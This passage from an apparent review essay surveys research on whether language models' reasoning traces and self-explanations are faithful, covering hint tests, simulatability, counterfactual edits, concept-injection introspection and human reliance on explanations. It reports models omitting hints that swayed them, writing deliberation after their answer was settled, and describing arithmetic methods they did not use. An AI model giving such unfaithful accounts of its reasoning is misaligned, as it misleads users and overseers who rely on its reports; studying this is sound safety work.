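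Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the final answers may have been short and given few reasons of any kind, since the prompt asked only for a choice among four options. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

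In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, some of them newer and much larger than those in Young's study. They planted information about the user's preferences instead of an answer to a test question. In one scenario, the model had to discuss a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. It could learn the user's politics from a summary or from raw material such as Slack messages, placed either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. They then checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

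All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The difference between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name the source of everything they relied on did not reliably help. For seven models, it narrowed the gap between the two channels in how often they silently followed a preference, but for four it widened that gap. In some cases the gap narrowed only because models became less open about information in the user's message.

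An answer can match a preference by coincidence, so Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The result could matter for a hospital, where a diagnostic model might well retrieve patients' records through a tool. If an earlier doctor's note in the record influenced the model, it might be less likely to acknowledge this in its trace than if the user had typed the same note into the chat.

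*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their leading closed models by mid-October 2026, and found that none had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's reports showed that unfaithful reasoning persisted but was becoming less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI's reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Because the companies use different tests, these findings do not show which company's models are more faithful, or how any would compare with the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

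### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model's computation has many parts working at once, and no short text could describe them all. An explanation might leave out the hint and still be right about other things that led to the answer.

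They began by repeating the usual test on three small models. At least 80% of the answers that switched came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. To see whether this reasoning had contributed to the answers, in one test they replaced it with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so at least some of the reasoning had affected the answers.

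Another test separated two routes by which a hint can work. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, Zaman and Srivastava gave the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. Let *x* be the question without the hint, *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it writes when it sees the hint. If *p*(*x*, *c*) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the indirect effect of the hint is the average of

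*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 20% after its original reasoning and 45% after the reasoning it wrote when given the hint. Then the indirect effect is 25 percentage points, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint. For hints about a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models on every task. Results for two larger models were more mixed, and for one of them the effect of the metadata hint was negative.

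They also had the small models write many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With the other kinds of hint, the chance barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a patient will usually read only one explanation, so this finding offers them little reassurance.

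The study used an unreliable program to detect whether reasoning mentioned a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers therefore repeated two of their tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation can omit a hint and still describe reasoning that affected the answer. But such an explanation can badly mislead someone who relies on its process claim. Suppose a note in the patient's record says that another doctor suspects heart disease. The note leads the model to write a one-sided paragraph about her chest pain and the abnormal tracing, and the paragraph leads it to the diagnosis. The stated reasons did contribute, but a hospital official who read them would not know that the model might reach a different diagnosis for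 a patient with the same symptoms but no note.

Hint tests can detect this kind of omission, unlike tests that replace the reasoning with dots. But they check only whether an explanation mentions the hint, so one that mentions the professor passes even if everything else it says about the model's process is false.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

A reasoning trace can also mislead readers about when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems. Unlike the other experiments in this section, theirs examined the models' internal states. After each step of a trace, they used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for possible words, to estimate the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model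 as committed once this probability passed 30%, and compared that with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In the most common kind of mismatch, 58% of those detected, the probability had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of these steps, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, which suggests that the models did not need the steps. The match rate depended heavily on the task, and was 91% for one model on a set of symbolic logic problems but 4% for another on a set of planning problems.

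A threshold of 30% is a low bar for commitment, although thresholds from 10% to 50% gave stable results. The measure also tracks only the answer, so the later steps might have effects it does not detect. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but they use the word to describe when the steps occur and do not claim that the steps serve no purpose.

Such a step can still be a good argument, like a proof that a mathematician writes after seeing the answer at once. But on many problems, the trace does not seem to record how the model reached its answer, though people usually assume it does.

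### Predicting what the model will do next

Hint tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer, since otherwise there is no influence for the model to acknowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this to become a bigger problem as models improve. They propose a test that does not require tricking the model. If an explanation correctly describes how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case. Researchers call this property simulatability.

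One of their seven datasets contains records of patients who may have heart disease. With these records, the test works as follows:

1. A model reads a patient's record, says whether she has heart disease and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another record in the dataset that differs in one or two features, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first model's answer, and predicts what the first model will say about the other patient.
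4. The predictor makes the prediction again after also reading the explanation.
5. The first model gives its answer for the other patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers repeat this for many pairs of records. Let *A*₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them. The normalized simulatability gain is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

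The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%, which means they eliminated about 27% of the errors. A gain of 100% means the predictor made no errors after reading the explanations, and a negative gain means the explanations made its predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Besides heart disease, the cases concerned diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. Explanations helped the predictors for every model tested, with gains from 11% to 37%. The table gives results for six of the models, and its last column shows how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

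| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

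Newer models have since replaced all the closed models in the study. It is hard to guess how the newer ones would do, because the study found no simple trend. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family but not among the closed models, and letting models reason for longer made little difference.

The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse. A hospital therefore could not assume that a model that gives informative explanations in diabetes cases also gives informative explanations of its choices between patients.

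A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question is hard to predict, however good its explanations are. To measure this effect, the researchers had two of the models answer the questions repeatedly. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of about 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. So randomness did not cause most of the shortfall.

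### Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might improve predictions of a model's behaviour without containing any information specific to that model. For example, an explanation that cites chest pain and an abnormal tracing as evidence of heart disease may help the predictor because most competent models would treat those findings in the same way. The improvement would then come from the support claim, that the findings are evidence of heart disease, and the process claim, that the model relied on them, would add nothing.

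The predictions may also have improved because explanations made the predictors less likely to expect a different answer when the case changed slightly. Without explanations, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same, depending on the predictor. With explanations, the rate fell to between 12% and 20%. Any sensible explanation might have had some of this effect by reminding the predictor why the original answer was reasonable.

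To test these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The advantage remained even when the other model was stronger.

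Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though settling that question requires other kinds of experiment. In every family, the substitute explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain that the models' own explanations did, so little of the benefit depends on such knowledge. Even if explanations help a reader predict a model, it doesn't follow that most of their claims about its workings are true. She may mostly be learning from them how a reasonable system would treat such cases, which is useful as long as the model behaves like one.

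### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. The principle applies equally to this case, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

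Each model answered each case only once, so a single reversal could be chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar reversal on the same question. The obvious interpretation is that the pedestrians' gender influenced both models and that neither mentioned it. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect this, because the stated principle is reasonable and fits the choice.

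The study did not generally find that explanations were most misleading about sensitive characteristics. In the income cases, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task, and less because they hide social bias.

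Some explanations can therefore be badly wrong even when the average gain is 35%. The measure describes a model's explanations as a group, so a patient cannot use it to determine whether hers is misleading. It also does not check individual claims, such as the one about age.

### Human predictors

The predictors in this study were AI models, and people may use explanations differently. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

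Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of only about 5% by the formula above. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Considering the question a second time may account for some of this rise in confidence, but the increase was far out of proportion to the improvement in accuracy.

Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and less well when a persuasive detail turned out to be irrelevant. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

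When Hong and Roth used AI models as predictors instead, explanations improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains may be partly an artefact, because the models could apparently decline to predict, and explanations may have made them decline less often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

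This small study is a reason not to assume that an explanation which helps an AI predictor will help a patient as much. It does not show that people would gain nothing from the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested, because GPT-4 is an old model and general-knowledge questions differ from medical records, where the same few features appear in every case.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

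Researchers can ask the model directly what its explanation implies about other cases, instead of leaving an observer to work it out. For example, they could ask the model that diagnosed heart disease what small change to the record would reverse its diagnosis. If it replied that the diagnosis would be different for a woman of 35, they could change the age in the record and see whether the diagnosis changed. Researchers call such a reply a counterfactual self-explanation.

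In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models on tasks that included deciding whether a film review was positive or negative and judging how two sentences were logically related. Each model gave its answer, edited the text as little as possible to change that answer, and then judged the edited text. The researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation if the model's answer changed.

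The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

This is a more direct test than prediction, because each explanation makes a claim about the model's behaviour that is either true or false. But passing it may not take much self-knowledge. A model that replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review will probably change its own answer, and probably any other competent model's too. To separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of itself, researchers would have to compare a model's edits with edits that other models wrote for it, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations.

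The results also depended on how researchers asked for the edit. When the model first had to identify the main reasons for its answer, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked. However, the edits were not consistently more faithful, and overall they changed the model's answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons made the explanations look better to a human reader but made them worse guides to what the model would do.

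## Evidence on whether models have access to what they report

We normally expect a witness to have been in a position to know. If a woman says that a car ran a red light, it matters whether she could see the light or was indoors and is inferring what probably happened. The same question arises for process claims. When the diagnostic model generates "her age played no part", it may have some access to the computation behind the diagnosis, or it may only be producing what a doctor would plausibly write. The simulatability tests do not show which, because other models' explanations helped the predictors almost as much as the model's own.

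### What people know about their own reasons

People know less about their own reasons than one might expect. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly preferred the one on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers cited qualities of the fabric, such as its knit or sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

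Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the process behind a judgment and instead explain it from a general theory of why people choose things, such as the common belief that people choose stockings for their fabric. In other experiments, outsiders given only a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. Such an account is right whenever the theory fits the case, but the person giving it is no better placed than an outsider to know the cause.

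These findings support a parity argument for models. People confabulate, sincerely giving false accounts of why they did something, but nobody concludes that they cannot testify about their reasons, so a model's false accounts should not disqualify it either. This is a good argument against the view that a testifier must describe its own workings perfectly, but it gives a reader much less reason to believe the model. The shoppers testified, but someone who knows about the experiment should not believe what they said about position, and has some reason to doubt other people's accounts of similar choices.

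One reply is that we know more about where people's reports about themselves go wrong than about where models' reports do. Psychologists have studied these human errors for decades, and everyone has long experience of other people. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that people's reports of what they sense vary with the strength of the stimulus, and that they fail to match the underlying state in recognisable conditions such as blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. We therefore have grounds for believing a patient about how much her chest hurts while doubting her explanation of why she chose her doctor. We have no comparable account of where models' reports fail, and a new version of a model may make an old account out of date.

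Another reply is that people can be questioned and held to account. A doctor who says that age did not influence her decisions can review her past cases with a colleague, and she may lose standing if the cases show that it did. This gives her a motive to be careful without giving her access to what influenced her. A shopper fined for every wrong answer would still not have known that position affected the choice. Researchers can also question a model in ways that nobody could question a person, by giving it the same case a thousand times or by altering its internal state between answers.

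### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of how it reached an answer with the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

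The answer claim is true, and so is the support claim, since the schoolbook method shows that the sum is 95 and a reader can check it. Only the process claim is false. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. On this account, it learned two separate skills, and nothing in its training made them match.

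The parallel method does not seem limited to one model, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the same kinds of internal feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The evidence about self-explanation is weaker, because it is a single example and the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. One could also read "how did you do it?" as a request for a good method, which would make the model's reply reasonable.

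Researchers using the same tools have also found accurate accounts. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, its written steps matched an intermediate step inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. A reader who saw only the text could not tell which account was accurate.

### Knowing more than an outsider could

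A model could describe its workings accurately without having access to them, by relying on a good theory of how such models work. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. A woman can feel that she is hungry, for example, while her friend has to infer it from how long ago she ate. For a model, the test is whether it describes itself better than another system can with the same outside evidence.

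*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Felix Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it was using information the records did not contain.

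Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this is privileged access but point out that the model may simply have been simulating itself. Someone can predict what she would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and noticing what appeals to her, without knowing anything about how her tastes work. A model might likewise predict its answer by running much the same computation that would produce it. That could be enough for the hospital official, because if the model could reliably predict its diagnosis for the same patient at 35, the official would learn whether age mattered, however the model made the prediction.

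Siyuan Song and colleagues obtained negative results in two studies. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they asked models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the replies followed the style of the sentence. A model told to write something "crazy" generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and anyone reading the sentence could have made the same guess.

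Training may help models explain their own answers more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model to find out what affected its answers, then trained explainer models to predict the results. In one task, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict whether the first model's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. In another, it had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced part of the first model's internal state with the state from a different sentence. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

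| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The gap between the first two rows is evidence of privileged access, since both models had the same training. The last row is closer to what a user gets by asking "why?". The hints changed Qwen's answer in about half the cases, but before training it predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. A larger model might do better without special training, though the hint studies described earlier give little reason to assume so.

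In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what kind of text activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, but two close variants of it scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70, and a Llama model nearly nine times larger scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller one. The advantage seems to come from similar internal states, which a model shares with its near relatives, so it may not be evidence that the model was looking inward.

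### Injecting a concept

In all these experiments, researchers compared a model's reports with facts about the model. A more direct way to find out whether a report depends on an internal state is to change the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called concept injection, which works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing each word. The main experiment went as follows:

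1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "poetry", and subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents poetry.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to the model's activations while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent reply, reports an injected thought before using the word, and identifies the concept correctly.

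Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all of which Anthropic has since superseded. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials when he injected a concept at the most effective place and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no model claimed to detect anything. The successes are hard to explain as inferences from the models' own writing, because the models reported the injection before the concept had appeared in the text.

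Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. The first was that interfering with a model's activations can make it say yes more often in general, as *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The second was that the injection made the model more inclined to mention poetry, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. He therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about a concept of its choice, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

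Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model said there was no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had clearly affected the model's wording but not its report of whether a thought had been injected. Even correct reports often included details that nobody could verify, such as how intense or unnatural the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up.

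Another of his experiments tested something closer to an ordinary process claim. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on rereading the conversation. But a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong, as this one was, since the model had not written the word in either case.

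Studies since Lindsey's have found both stronger and weaker evidence that models can report their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where the model locates it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, and let the model name 71.2% of concepts that were not in its training. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), however, researchers injected a state that represents pain, and it changed the model's behaviour. They could still read the state from the activations where the answer formed, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control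 trials, and the one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. Information in a model can therefore affect its behaviour without appearing in what it reports about itself.

### Rival explanations

Singh and colleagues argue that the evidence for introspection is weaker than it looks. They begin with experiments in which researchers calculate a label for each sentence from a model's activations, show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. The models apparently worked out the labels from the sentences, without needing access to their own activations. In one such experiment, a simple classifier that had only the input text did as well as the model. In another version, the researchers used labels that did not follow the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy dropped to little better than always guessing the more common label.

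A model could also guess at how it reached its own conclusion. If a patient's record shows that she is elderly and her tracing is ambiguous, the model might guess that her age mattered, and so might anyone else who read the record.

Concept injection avoids this problem, because the text is the same whether or not there is an injection. Singh and colleagues suggest, however, that the model detects something unusual without detecting that its activations have been altered. Lindsey's experiment could not distinguish between the two, since the only unusual trials were those with an injection. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also tended to report these prompts as injected thoughts. When the models were given the further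 option of answering that the prompt had been tampered with, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their explanation may not apply to those models. It also doesn't explain how a model that notices something odd could identify the injected concept as poetry. But the injection itself makes the word more likely to come up, as Lindsey found when he asked unrelated questions. One mechanism could detect the oddness while another produced the word, and the result would look like a correct report of a thought about poetry.

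In their view, a model introspects only if it represents facts about its own representations, and a good success rate cannot show that it does. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers were too large might be very reliable without meeting this standard. A reader doesn't need the standard to be met, since she can rely on a smoke alarm that has no concept of smoke. The more serious problem for her is that a detector of unusual states would not help with the claim about age. It is not unusual for age to influence a diagnosis, so the detector would probably report nothing whether or not age had influenced this one.

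### Reports that bypass the state

A model trained to describe itself accurately can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. Causal bypass, a term they take from Morris and Plunkett, occurs when a report depends on something correlated with the state it describes and not on the state itself. For example, a caretaker who reports the boiler's temperature by looking at the weather outside might usually be right, because people turn the heating up on cold days, but he would still report a hot boiler on cold days after it had broken down.

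To test whether models have access to what they report, researchers chose very simple states, such as how active a single artificial neuron was at a given word, and trained models to report the value. On new text, the reports followed the true values closely. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports often failed to follow the new value. They followed it fairly well for some neurons in the early layers of the network, where the correlation reached 0.86, but for late layers they were no better than chance unless the word came at the very end of the text.

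Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by including replaced values in the training, so that a model could succeed only by using the neuron itself. This also made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali for a model trained on English examples. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of the training. The models were mostly small and reported single numbers, and replacing something like "the influence of age" with a known value is much harder.

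The result affects how much we can conclude from Qwen's 83.4% score on hints. Tang and colleagues cite that study as an example of training a model on experimental results, which does not rule out a bypass. Qwen may have learned that hints tend to change its answer on difficult questions, and then judged how difficult each question was. That would be useful knowledge about itself, but not knowledge of what the hint did in a particular case.

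A model's reports about its reasoning may be reliable even if they bypass that reasoning, as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose that in the hospital where a model is trained, age affects its diagnosis mainly when a patient's tracing is ambiguous. The model might learn to report that age mattered whenever the tracing was ambiguous, and its reports would usually be right. At another hospital with better equipment and fewer ambiguous tracings, the model might deny that age mattered in many cases where age was decisive. A reliabilist could call the reports justified in the first hospital but not in the second, although they would read the same in both.

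### Reference and causation

Šekrst traces where models' statements about themselves come from. She studied two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions from many stages of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text that Pythia learned from. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo's general text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers then used to turn OLMo into an assistant.

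The finished assistant's statements about itself depended heavily on how she asked. She asked each question 25 times. It denied being conscious 23 times when asked plainly, and claimed to be conscious 19 times when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with details such as a walk by a river. She concludes that the denials are no better evidence than the claims. That conclusion would also remove the double standard that Petruzella complains about.

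Her argument rests on two conditions that a statement must meet to count as evidence of the state it describes. She takes them from earlier philosophical work on testimony and self-reference. Under the reference condition, the statement must be about the system that produced it. Under the causation condition, the state must have helped produce the statement. If someone plays a recording of a woman saying that it is raining, a listener learns nothing about today's weather, because that weather had no part in producing the words. A statement can meet the causation condition and still be inaccurate.

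Šekrst applies the conditions to statements about consciousness, but they also fit the claim that the patient's age played no part. On reference, the claim could be about the model's computation, or it could be the sort of remark that a doctor in its training data would make about her own reasoning. Šekrst does not dispute that the "I" in an assistant's reply may refer to the system, and it seems fair to read the claim about age that way too. But she also expects a system's account to stay the same when only the framing changes. The hospital official could test this by asking two copies of the model about the same diagnosis, one why it ignored the patient's age and the other why it gave her age so much weight. The diagnosis has already been made, so how the model reached it cannot have changed. If the two accounts differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the wording of the question is probably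 affecting both.

The causation condition is harder to test. Changing the age in the record can show whether the model's statement is true, but not whether the statement depends on what it describes, since the model might write the same sentence about every patient. To test for dependence, researchers would have to leave the record unchanged, find the internal state through which age affects the diagnosis, and strengthen or block its effect. They would then check whether the sentence disappeared when age mattered and returned when it did not. Šekrst adds that they must identify the state independently of what the model says about it, since otherwise they might only be manipulating the model's tendency to say such things. She thinks concept injection meets this standard, but unreliably and only for a narrow range of states. None of the experiments described here tested a diagnosis this way.

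Another problem with the claim about age is that it is a denial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable, and that a model's report cannot establish that something is absent. The point about absence is made about hidden objectives and deceptive reasoning, but it applies to ordinary influences as well. A model that failed to detect the effect of age would write the same sentence as one that had checked and found no effect.

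Lindsey's figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 500 of 1,000 trials, and the model detects 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. It will report an injected thought in 100 trials, always correctly, and deny one in the other 900. Only 500 of those denials, or about 56%, will be correct, and a reader who ignored the model and assumed there was no injection would be right 50% of the time. If models' reports about ordinary influences follow the same pattern, which nobody has yet established, the official should take it seriously when a model says that age affected a diagnosis, but give little weight to a denial.

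## Experiments on how people respond to AI explanations

That advice helps only if the official can adjust her trust to the evidence. Reductionists about testimony also expect readers to tell good sources from bad ones, and non-reductionists expect them to stop believing a claim when they meet a defeater. Experiments can test whether readers do either.

In most of the experiments below, people see a question and an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to accept the answer. The researchers choose the questions so that a known share of the answers, often half, is wrong. An explanation that makes people accept right and wrong answers equally often persuades them without helping them tell the two apart, as the earlier calculation implies.

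### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from academic and professional exams or from trivia quizzes. Across pairs of one right and one wrong answer, readers of the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher probability only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which readers did not see, ranked the pairs correctly about 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

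Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers ranked 54% of pairs of answers correctly with long explanations and 57% when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. The wording mattered more than the length. When the researchers looked only at cases in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates of whether the model was correct were more accurate. Readers' own answers did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to find better ones.

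Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, measured decisions instead of estimates. Their 320 participants judged whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, and much of the increase was in following wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

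Experienced evaluators responded similarly. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation competition. They worked without AI, with a model's pass-or-reject recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale, and the researchers compared their decisions with those of four experts. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. When a rationale was included, evaluators followed the recommendations more often and were less likely to challenge them when they were wrong.

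*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system, even when it was wrong. Most earlier studies had concluded that explanations helped, but they generally used systems that were much more accurate than people, so anything that made people agree with the system would improve their results.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An explanation can contain a defeater, which is a reason to doubt it. For example, a reader may notice that it gives two different dates for the same event. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people respond to such contradictions. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult objective questions, including factual ones, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came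 with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

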